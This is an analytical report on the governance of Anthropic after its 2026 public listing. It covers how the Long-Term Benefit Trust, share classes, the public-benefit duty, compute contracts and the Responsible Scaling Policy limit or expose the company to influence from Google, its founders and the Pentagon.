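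One-year terms also make a trustee easy to replace. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was no longer a trustee by October 2026. Of the five original trustees, only Shah remains.

According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Bernanke's appointment, the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. A trustee who votes for a cautious director therefore loses no money if a delayed model lowers the share price. The founders, by contrast, hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares.

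Trustees barred from holding Anthropic shares could still have ties to Google, for example by running a charity or think tank that accepts its donations. When the CMA asked about such connections in 2024, Anthropic answered that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had worked at Google. Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs joined later, so that answer covers only Shah among today's trustees. Nothing in the careers that Lichtenberg describes suggests that the other three have worked for Google.

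### What the Trust cannot do

The Trust cannot order Anthropic to release a model or hold one back. It also could not vote on an ordinary shareholder resolution about safety testing, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives it no vote on such matters. Popular AI reports that, under the company's first filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

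This is hard to reconcile with Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, which describes a Trust that can block important decisions. Both accounts can be right if the Journal meant that the Trust acts through its directors. Suppose the trustees believe a model is too dangerous to release. They can advise the board to wait and, if it disagrees, replace their own directors with others who will vote to wait. That threat is powerful but poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for next week, because the trustees would first have to learn about the problem, agree among themselves and find replacements willing to serve.

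Anthropic must tell the Trust about certain actions in advance. The two examples loops gives from the pre-listing charter are transfers of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of Anthropic's shares. The trustees might therefore learn in advance if Google were going to get its own copy of a powerful Claude model. Neither example covers an ordinary launch, in which customers use the model but Anthropic keeps it. The rule requires only notice, so the trustees would have to act through their directors to stop a transfer.

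### The seat that employees can decide

According to Anthropic's amended filing, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its four directors. The exception is the "designated" director, one of the four. When the Trust elects this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网.

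For example, the trustees might choose an AI safety researcher who wants much longer testing before each release. If the committee objects and the employees side with it, the Trust would not get that director. The Trust would then have three directors, and the general shareholder vote, in which the founders have a majority, would elect three. Anthropic's employees would in effect decide which side gets the seventh vote.

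Employees cast such votes through their Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues, which fits the designated seat well.

The employees might not be neutral. They own Anthropic stock, which now has a public price, so they can see what a delayed model costs them. But many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they know more about its models than outside shareholders do. It is hard to predict which would matter more. Google's staff would have no vote even if they worked alongside Anthropic's engineers, since only Anthropic employees receive Class E shares.

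The founders may also influence the nominating committee, which decides whether to challenge the Trust's choice. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because one holder has more than half of the votes for directors, so it does not have to fill this committee with independent directors. If Anthropic used this exemption, founders could sit on the committee.

### How others can overrule the Trust

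Anthropic designed the Trust so that shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Before the listing, the Financial Times reported that this would require the approval of holders of 85 percent of the voting power. Google's shares had no votes, so they did not count toward that figure.

Their lack of votes slightly lowered the share of ownership needed to reach the threshold. If 28 of a company's 100 shares are non-voting, 85 percent of the votes means 85 percent of the other 72 shares, or about 61. The owners of about 61 percent of the company could then overrule the trustees without the support of the non-voting shareholders.

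The old 85 percent threshold would be a serious obstacle for the founders today. Including their personal shares, they have about 61 percent of the general vote, so they would need about 62 percent of the other Class A holders' votes. They would have to persuade large investment funds, and the trustees could campaign against them.

Mowshowitz concludes that, under the terms Anthropic has now filed, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The designated seat is the clearest example. The employees' role seems to go further, since Popular AI writes that Class E shares vote on "specified protections". It is less clear whether the new terms replace the 85 percent threshold or add a second route alongside it. Either way, the founders no longer seem to need outside shareholders if the employees agree with them.

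This makes the Trust more vulnerable to people inside Anthropic and less so to people outside it. Under the 85 percent rule, an investor who bought Google's entire stake could have voted on a change, although the stake would carry 9.3 percent of the general vote today, too little to block the change alone. If the founders and employees decide, that investor has no role.

An ordinary charter amendment is a less likely way to weaken the Trust. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could use its class vote to veto an amendment that took away its board seats. The charter before the listing also required the Trust's consent before anyone could convert that share into common stock. For these reasons, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

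Google's shares matter for one right connected with the Trust, the right to enforce it. Anthropic has said that the trust agreement gives this right to groups of stockholders that have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Non-voting shares are equity, and Google has been an investor for years, so it might qualify as part of such a group. It could then presumably ask a court to make the trustees follow the agreement, but it could not use that right to choose directors or overturn the trustees' reasonable decisions.

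| Decision | Who decides | Do Google's Class N shares count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electing three of the Trust's directors | The Trust | No |
| Electing the designated director | The Trust, or the employees if the committee objects | No |
| Electing the other three directors | The Founder LLC and Class A holders | No |
| Choosing trustees | The trustees | No |
| Overruling the Trust | The founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's account | Almost certainly not |
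| Ending public benefit status | The board, then the general vote | Probably not |
| Suing over the public-benefit duty | Any stockholder above a threshold | Yes |

### What the public-benefit duty requires

The Trust elects directors but does not give them orders. These directors have the same legal duties as those the founders elect. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance profit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose.

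A dispute between eBay and the classified-advertising site craigslist shows why this legal form matters. eBay bought 28.4 percent of craigslist in 2004 and later started a competing site. The founders of craigslist, who wanted to keep it a community service, adopted measures to limit eBay's power. eBay sued, and in 2010 a Delaware court struck down some of the measures, including one meant to stop eBay from buying more shares. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not defend such a measure by saying that they did not want to maximize the company's value for stockholders.

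If Google complained that Anthropic's directors had given up $2 billion in sales by holding back a model, the directors could reply that the law requires them to consider the interests of people the model might harm. Delaware law treats directors as having met their duty to balance these interests if their decision was informed and disinterested and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read the test results, discussed them and chose to wait would easily meet that standard.

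A board that read the same results and decided to release the model would probably also meet the public-benefit duty, because the duty does not specify how much weight each interest deserves. It protects directors who give up profit for safety but does not require them to, so it helps limit Google's control only if the directors already want to resist.

Only stockholders can sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance these interests, and Google easily owns enough stock to do so. A holding worth $2 million is enough, which was about 24,100 shares at the offer price, and the law does not require the shares to carry votes. People harmed by a model could not bring such a suit, although they might have other claims against the company.

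Google would still face difficulties in court. Delaware judges have decided very few cases about the balancing duty, so neither side would have much precedent. Google would also be suing on behalf of Anthropic or all its stockholders. A court could reject a plaintiff whose interests conflict with theirs, and Google would be open to that objection because it competes directly with Anthropic. Damages from individual directors would be hard to win, because under Delaware law failing to balance the interests properly is not in itself bad faith unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

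Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised an annual report. The first, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), measures the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety. It closes with two pages of commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith." Because the company assesses itself, outsiders should treat the report as the company's argument in its own favor, but stockholders can later compare its statements with what Anthropic did.

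### How Anthropic could stop being a public benefit corporation

Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote before a public benefit corporation could give up that status. Now the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must approve it, unless the company's charter sets a higher requirement.

Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher requirement, the Founder LLC's 50.1 percent would be enough for shareholder approval. But the founders could not start the process alone, because the board has to make the proposal. If all seven board seats were filled, the Trust's four directors could block it. If one of their seats were empty and the vote split evenly, the chief executive could break the tie, assuming that rule survived the listing.

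Google could not vote on the change at either stage, and after the Fox and Snap ruling a Delaware court would probably not give Class N holders a separate vote on it.

Anthropic could also lose its public-benefit status by merging into an ordinary company, though here too the board would have to approve first. When an ordinary Delaware company puts itself up for sale, its board must normally seek the best price. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to reject a high bid. Anthropic's board could turn down the highest bidder because it expected that company to release dangerous models.

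### The critics' case and the defenders' reply

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 but still had not published the agreement that governs it three years later. Loops complained about this in early October 2026 and also asked Anthropic to publish a voting agreement that the Trust appears to have signed. Such an agreement could require the Trust to appoint certain directors, which would make it less independent than it appears. Voting agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so this one may no longer apply. Even so, the Trust chose directors for more than two years while outsiders could not tell whether the agreement restricted its choices.

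The late October filings addressed part of this complaint, because Anthropic had to describe its governance to investors. These disclosures deserve more trust than the company's earlier blog posts, since a misleading description would expose it to lawsuits. The timing still supports the critics, because Anthropic explained the rules in detail when securities law required it to, after years of citing the Trust as a reason to trust the company.

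Mowshowitz objects that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," and the trustees' careers support him. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI alignment researchers, was an original trustee but left in April 2024. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had built a career in alignment, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are supposed to have.

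Defenders can fairly reply that the trustees ordinarily choose directors and do not evaluate models. Bernanke knows how institutions fail under pressure, Fontaine knows national security, and both can hire advisers. But in a dispute over test results, trustees without technical knowledge would depend on explanations from Anthropic's managers, whom they are supposed to check. They could reduce that dependence by filling the vacant fifth position with someone who has technical knowledge.

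A more serious objection is that the founders can overrule the Trust, which exists partly to hold them to their promises. Anthropic replies that the Trust is an experiment and needs a way to correct mistakes. Five trustees who choose their own successors might appoint friends or lose interest, and without an override nobody could remove them. Requiring the employees' agreement is a reasonable compromise, since it prevents the founders from acting alone and the staff have some understanding of what is at stake.

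That compromise would be most fragile during a crisis. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, its employees had no formal vote, but their revolt helped reverse the decision. Anthropic's employees would have votes on some questions, and popular founders would be asking for their support. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual structure.

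The critics' points matter less for Google's influence than for the founders' power. An override by founders and employees gives Google no votes, and a trustee can be independent of Google without understanding neural networks. The criticisms would become relevant to Google's influence if the founders wanted to give way to Google. The Trust would then be the main formal obstacle, and the founders could try to remove it with the employees' help.

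### If Google wanted a model released

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a newly finished Claude model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks. The board decides to delay its release for three months. Google has already set aside chips to serve the model to its cloud customers and wants it released now.

Google would probably approach Anthropic's managers first. It could insist on a meeting if its consultation right survived the listing, and could still contact them informally if it did not. It could argue that the tests are too strict or that competitors are about to release something similar. Even if the managers fully agreed, they could not release the model against the board's decision.

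Google would therefore have to change the board's mind. It has no seat, so it cannot propose a vote or take part in one, but it can write to the directors and hope that one of them raises the matter again. With all seven seats filled, a release would need four votes, including at least one from a director the Trust elected. While one of the Trust's seats is empty, the three directors the Trust did not elect could approve a release on their own if Dario Amodei was among them and could still break ties.

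If the directors refused, Google could not replace them, because its shares have no vote for the three seats that shareholders fill. It could appeal to the trustees, who can remove the directors they chose, but the trustees have no financial reason to help and would have to explain why they had dismissed people for being careful. If the trustees tried to change the designated director, the committee could object and the employees might have the final say.

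Google might next encourage the founders to overrule the Trust, but it would have no vote in that decision either. The founders would need to win over their employees, including some who had run the tests, during a dispute over a dangerous model. The dispute would very likely reach the press.

A lawsuit is the only step Google could take without anyone's permission. But its legal case is weak, the three months would probably be over before a judge ruled, and Google would have to argue publicly that Anthropic should release a hacking tool sooner.

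The same rules would apply if Google instead wanted Anthropic to delay a new model to protect Gemini, but Google could make a more persuasive argument. It could send the trustees a technical report on the model's dangers, which they would have good reason to read and which might be correct. Owning no shares protects the trustees well against bribes, but less well against a competitor with a sound safety argument and a commercial motive for making it. They would need independent experts to tell them whether the danger justified the delay.

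None of these rules prevents Google from trying to influence decisions it cannot vote on. It could promise Anthropic's managers more chips if they released a model sooner, or suggest that the next delivery might be late. The directors could still refuse, but they would have to consider how refusing might harm the company.

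## Google as supplier of chips, cloud services and customers

Google supplies Anthropic with chips, data-center capacity and a route to business customers. Critics mainly argue that this position gives Google more power than votes would. If Google stopped or slowed its deliveries, Anthropic would have to train models more slowly or turn customers away. Anthropic's directors know this when they vote, so Google may not need a vote to influence them.

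The argument holds even for directors and trustees who have no money at stake. Losing computing power would hurt Anthropic's safety research as well as its sales, and a company that has fallen behind has less influence on the rest of the industry. A director who cares only about safety could therefore prefer releasing one model early to losing a quarter of the company's chips.

### The TPU agreements

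Anthropic began buying Google's chips on a large scale in October 2025, when it announced that it would use up to one million TPUs and bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies measure data centers by power because electricity limits how many chips a data center can run.

Demand soon outgrew these plans. The popularity of Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programmers and office workers, surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled for more computing capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In March it signed a hosting agreement with Google, which the two companies amended as late as October. In April it made another deal with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google develop TPUs. Anthropic's finance chief called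 the April deal "our most significant compute commitment to date," as quoted in *How Amazon, Google, Broadcom, and Anthropic Are Rewriting the Rules*.

The Decoder's *anthropic commits 200 billion to google cloud over five years* reports that Google is providing five gigawatts under these arrangements and that Anthropic will pay $200 billion over five years from 2027. The prospectus gives a lower figure, a minimum of $121.3 billion through July 2033. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, warns that the two figures may cover different agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Google is only one supplier of that capacity, and Anthropic omits the estimate from its table of commitments.

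Some TPUs will reach Anthropic without going through Google's cloud. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, noted that Broadcom planned to sell them directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom. The equipment is probably TPUs. Google can't switch off chips in buildings it doesn't run, but Anthropic would still depend on it for later generations, because Google owns the TPU design, writes much of the software, and presumably has to give Broadcom permission to sell the chips.

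Google's share of Anthropic's computing contracts depends on how one treats these TPUs. The table's total of $900.9 billion comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026). The figure for cloud purchases comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) and dates from October, when Google's minimum was still $114.5 billion.

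| What counts as Google's | Compared with | Google's percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its minimum ($121.3 billion) | All commitments ($900.9 billion) | 13.5% |
| Its minimum in October ($114.5 billion) | Cloud purchases (at least $475 billion) | About 24% |
| Its minimum and the Broadcom leases ($282.5 billion) | All commitments | 31% |
| The same, plus all the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | All commitments plus that capacity | 40% to 41% |

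The lowest figure probably understates Google's importance, because the $900.9 billion includes rent for data centers that will hold other companies' chips. The highest figure reflects dependence on Google's technology more than dependence on its cloud. All four describe future spending, so they don't show how much of Claude runs on TPUs today.

### Customers who buy Claude through Google

A cloud marketplace is an online store where a business buys software through its existing cloud account. The marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $14.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The share rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. The nine-month figure implies that it fell to about 40 percent in the third quarter, so Anthropic has recently become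 less dependent on these stores.

Google's part of the 44 percent is not public. If the three companies sold equal amounts, Google's part would be about $4.9 billion, or 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

The Decoder reports that The Information attributed Google Cloud's 63 percent growth in early 2026 largely to Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. That would suggest a much larger share for Google, but resale alone can't explain that much growth. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by about $7.7 billion over the year, while Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was about $4.7 billion, of which all three marketplaces brought in perhaps $2.3 billion. Either the claim includes what Anthropic pays Google for computing power, or it is exaggerated.

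Marketplaces bill customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after taking a fee. Google could raise its fee, promote Gemini more prominently or delay offering a new Claude model. Anthropic has limited this risk by making its own contracts with marketplace customers and selling on all three major clouds. A business that could no longer get Claude from Google could buy it from Amazon or directly from Anthropic. Some would hesitate to switch, because large companies often promise to spend a fixed amount with one cloud provider and count marketplace purchases toward it.

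According to Zinner, Google also buys Claude for its own use or products, so it is Anthropic's customer as well as its investor, distributor and competitor. A dispute over one of these relationships could affect the other three.

### What the contracts allow

The published terms explain what Anthropic owes Google much better than what Google owes Anthropic.

| Subject | What is known |
| --- | --- |
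| Minimum spending | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends too little, with some adjustments and exceptions |
| Anthropic's right to leave | Only if Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Google's right to leave | Not public |
| Priority when chips are scarce | Not public |
| Acceptable use | Not public for this contract |
| Exclusivity | None in practice: Anthropic buys from and sells through Google's competitors |
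| A change in Anthropic's conduct, such as a delayed release | No known clause |

Google's acceptable-use terms could directly affect a release. Its standard terms for ordinary cloud customers let it suspend a service if a customer breaks its usage policy and does not fix the problem within 24 hours. Anthropic surely negotiated its own terms, but they may include something similar. If a Claude model on Google's machines began attacking other people's networks, such a clause would let Google shut it down. The risk of a shutdown would make Anthropic more cautious, which most people would welcome. But Google could also abuse a vaguely worded policy to obstruct a competitor's launch.

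The British regulator found in 2024 that Anthropic's agreements with Google gave Google no material influence over Anthropic, but it never read the main hosting agreement, which dates from March 2026. The public cannot read that agreement either. Rijo's list of the contracts Anthropic filed in October includes a chip lease but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic blacked out the price of each pod of chips in the documents it filed.

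American securities rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, such as one for most of its supplies. Anthropic's lawyers apparently decided that no single cloud contract was that important. This supports the defenders' case a little, since the company could face legal trouble if the lawyers were wrong. But Anthropic also had a good reason to keep the contracts from its competitors.

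### Moving Claude to other chips

Having several suppliers helps Anthropic only if it can move work between them. It runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. In its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic says it manages these "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners."

The chips are not fully interchangeable. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be copied to any of them, but the software that does the calculations has to suit the chip. Engineers rewrite the most heavily used routines, decide how to divide the model among thousands of connected chips, and check that the answers haven't changed, because small differences in rounding can affect which word the model produces next.

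In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One fault involved Google's compiler for TPUs, the program that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip, and sometimes caused Claude to ignore the most likely next word. Another error on TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Anthropic has already done much of this work for all its main chips, so it could shift customers' requests from TPUs to any idle GPUs or Trainium chips fairly quickly. Moving a half-finished training run would be harder, because engineers design a large run around the memory and connections of particular chips. Testers would also have to repeat some safety tests after a hurried move, since a fault like the one in the compiler could change how a model behaves.

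The bigger problem is finding spare chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating loss that quarter followed an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. A company already spending this much to fill gaps could not easily replace Google's capacity at short notice, even if its software ran perfectly everywhere.

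### A threat to cut off supply

If Anthropic delayed a model after a failed safety test, Google could threaten to stop supplying chips until Anthropic reversed its decision. Stopping deliveries would breach the contract unless its terms allowed it. Anthropic could sue, and if Google did not resume deliveries, Anthropic could end the contract and avoid paying the rest of the $121.3 billion minimum.

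Google would also damage its own investment. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value from the offer price would cost Google about $14.7 billion. According to Zinner, Google can waive its own 14.99 percent ownership limit, which could further increase its interest in Anthropic's success. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had also guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, as part of how it sells TPUs. Some of these guarantees cover Anthropic's leases, so if Anthropic lost its chips and stopped paying that rent, Google would have to pay instead.

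The lost sales would deter Google less. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum at an average of $16.5 billion a year, or about 4 percent of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. The same sum is about 24 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The chip shortage makes Google's chips very valuable to Anthropic, but it also makes Anthropic easier to replace, because Google could sell the capacity to another customer or use it for Gemini.

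Anthropic's other suppliers would reduce the harm. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), and AMD may supply chips for up to two more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). But much of this capacity is not yet available, and Anthropic plans to use all of it.

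SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models, is one of Anthropic's largest alternatives to Google and one of the least secure. Anthropic has arranged to rent Nvidia chips from it for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. That is more than twice the yearly average of Google's minimum. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, Zinner writes. SpaceXAI could therefore legally stop supplying Anthropic, which Google probably could not do, and Anthropic would then need Google more.

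Antitrust law would protect Anthropic from some kinds of pressure by Google more than others. If Google offered chips in return for holding back a Claude model, and Anthropic agreed, two competitors would be agreeing to keep a product off the market. American courts treat such deals very severely. A simple refusal to sell chips is harder to challenge, because companies may generally choose their customers. The main exception is when a monopolist ends a profitable relationship to harm a competitor. The ruling that Google has a monopoly in search does not cover AI chips, where Google competes with Nvidia, or cloud services, where Amazon and Microsoft are larger. Pressure to release a model early would carry less antitrust risk than pressure to delay one, because it would put more products on the market.

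An open threat is therefore unlikely. Google could lose more by making one than most single release decisions are worth to it, and the threat would give Anthropic evidence for a lawsuit.

### Slow delivery of scarce chips

Google could put pressure on Anthropic with less risk to itself by delivering chips late. It has to divide its TPUs among Gemini, Anthropic and its other cloud customers, whether or not anyone at Google considers Claude's safety tests when doing so. The rules for allocating chips in a shortage may be the most important undisclosed terms between the two companies.

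A deliberate delay would be hard to prove because ordinary delays are common. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but no similar right is known in its agreement with Google.

Even a modest delay could be expensive. Google's minimum averages about $4.1 billion a quarter. If a fifth of one quarter's capacity came three months late, Anthropic would have to replace about $825 million worth. At double the usual price, it would pay an extra $825 million, more than its entire operating loss in the third quarter.

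Google could more easily use late chip deliveries to delay a Claude model than to hurry one. Anthropic can't launch a popular model widely without machines to run it on, so a shortage alone postpones the launch. To speed up a launch, Google would have to promise extra chips or hint at future trouble, and either would require a conversation that someone might record.

A chip shortage could also reduce safety work without delaying a launch. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If chips ran short, managers could keep customers online by taking capacity from research, which includes training the next model and studying whether it is safe. Safety testers could then have fewer machines without the directors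 ever voting on a release.

This is the most plausible of the three forms of pressure. Google could apply it without committing a breach that Anthropic could easily prove, and could stop at any time. There is no public evidence that Google has done so. Google also has a financial reason to deliver, because under a minimum-spending contract it earns the money only as it provides the capacity. That reason is weaker when Gemini needs the same chips.

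### Restraint without any threat

Anthropic's managers might also avoid a decision because they expect it to cause trouble with Google, even if Google has asked for nothing. This is different from the ordinary pressure of large bills.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $107 million a day. Delaying a release does not reduce most of that bill, while about 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors in a filing. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in that filing.

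This pressure favors early releases, but Google is not its main source. Anthropic would owe most of the $900.9 billion even if it had never bought a TPU, and it would owe the same amount if Google owned no shares. The total includes contracts with other companies, so critics who treat all of it as Google's leverage overstate that leverage.

If Anthropic deferred to Google, it might schedule a launch around Google's chip deliveries, accept weaker limits on how Google uses Claude, or keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in Gemini. In 2024, the British regulator found no deference in Anthropic's commercial decisions, but Anthropic depended on Google far less then.

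The American search case slightly supports the critics. Anthropic's dependence on Google's money and chips led it to side with Google in a dispute with the government, apparently without any threat from Google. But Anthropic also had sound reasons of its own for doing so, and the dispute was not about safety.

Anthropic can reduce its deference to Google by using more suppliers or by owning its machines. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers. Anthropic would then control the buildings and the power supply, and Google could not slow its work by giving the space to another customer. But if Anthropic fills the buildings with TPUs, it will still need Google's designs for the next generation of chips.

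## Safety and release decisions under pressure in 2026

Two people at Anthropic ordinarily decide whether a model is safe enough to release: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives them the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

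### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's own experts first test the models and draft a Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. Amodei and the officer then approve the report, make their decision, and promptly send both to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors and trustees therefore usually learn of the decision after it is made.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so it releases many models between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analyzed, the company must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the board to see it first. The officer also approves individual releases.

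If Anthropic's decision relies heavily on what the policy calls marginal risk, the procedure changes, and both the board and the Trust must approve the report. For example, the company might conclude that AI models in general pose a high risk of helping terrorists, but argue that one more Claude model adds little risk because Gemini and ChatGPT already offer the same help.

| Decision | Who makes it | The Trust's part |
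| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary release | The chief executive and the officer | Receives the Risk Report afterward, and regular briefings |
| A release that depends on the marginal-risk argument | The same two, with the board and the Trust | Must approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose, the board approves | Gives advice |

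The marginal-risk rule lets the trustees hold up a release without replacing any directors. It may be one of the blocking powers that Bilanz mentions. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trustees, so this power is less secure than their right to elect directors.

The board can still overrule Amodei, but it would have to take up the question itself. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, because its agreement with California's attorney general lets a safety committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

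The policy gives investors no role in these decisions. It also bars organizations with a financial interest in Anthropic from reviewing its Risk Reports. This excludes Google, even though Google's AI researchers would be well qualified. Before the listing, the preferred shareholders' director, Yasmin Razavi, would have received the reports as a board member. loops thinks an unpublished investors' rights agreement probably gave her further powers, but Google had no vote in filling her seat.

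The officer must check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against the policy. If Google asked for a clause giving it new models before testers had finished with them, the officer would be expected to object. In October 2024 Anthropic gave this job to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. If he still holds it, both people who decide on releases have large fortunes in Anthropic shares, so they share an investor's incentives even though the policy protects them from an investor's orders.

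Google can also affect Anthropic's obligations through its own models. The policy commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If Google is about to finish one, the commitment lapses. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if all those with highly capable models can make a strong safety case. Google's safety practices can therefore weaken or strengthen Anthropic's duty to wait. This influence does not depend on Google's shares, and other leading developers have it too.

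### The Pentagon's demand

The US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

Amodei publicly refused to drop these limits on February 26, 2026. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice in March was narrower, applying to the use of Claude in military contracts.

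The contract was a small loss for investors, since its maximum value was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat because companies that sell to the military might stop using Claude altogether. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the designation could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Hegseth's original announcement was more dangerous still, because Google, Amazon and Nvidia all sell to the military and a literal reading would have cut Anthropic off from these main suppliers.

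Reuters reported in early March that several investors were trying to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with large investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. These investors may only have wanted Amodei to choose his words more carefully, not to drop the limits. Still, Anthropic kept the limits while investors were worried and the government was threatening its business. Of its decisions in 2026, this is the best evidence that it will accept a large financial risk over how people use its models.

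The case is much weaker evidence about Google. In March, Google announced that Claude would remain available to its cloud customers for work unrelated to defense, and Microsoft and Amazon made similar announcements. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief, but they signed as individuals. Google's announcement was meant to reassure customers and does not reveal what Google's executives told Amodei, if they told him anything.

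Google also stood to gain from Anthropic's refusal. In February 2025, it had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. That December, the Pentagon launched an internal AI service, GenAI.mil, with Gemini as its first model. In late April 2026, according to press reports, Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, terms close to those Anthropic had refused.

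By a rough calculation, Google was better off if Anthropic lost its military work but kept everything else. If Anthropic's entire $200 million contract had gone to Gemini, Google would have gained $200 million in sales, while its stake of about 14 percent in Anthropic would have lost a claim on $28 million in sales. But if the designation had reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, from the $350 billion at which Google invested that spring, Google's stake would have lost about $4.9 billion. Google's public conduct closely fits that interest, since it kept selling Claude to civilian customers and expanded its own military business.

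Google's funding is better evidence of its position than its announcements are. The two companies negotiated the $40 billion commitment during the dispute, and Google announced it in April while the designation was still in force. If Google had wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, this was a good time to insist, because Anthropic still needed the money. Yet Google paid the first installment immediately, and Anthropic kept its limits. Google most likely did not care enough about the limits to risk the deal, and it may also have preferred that Anthropic refuse.

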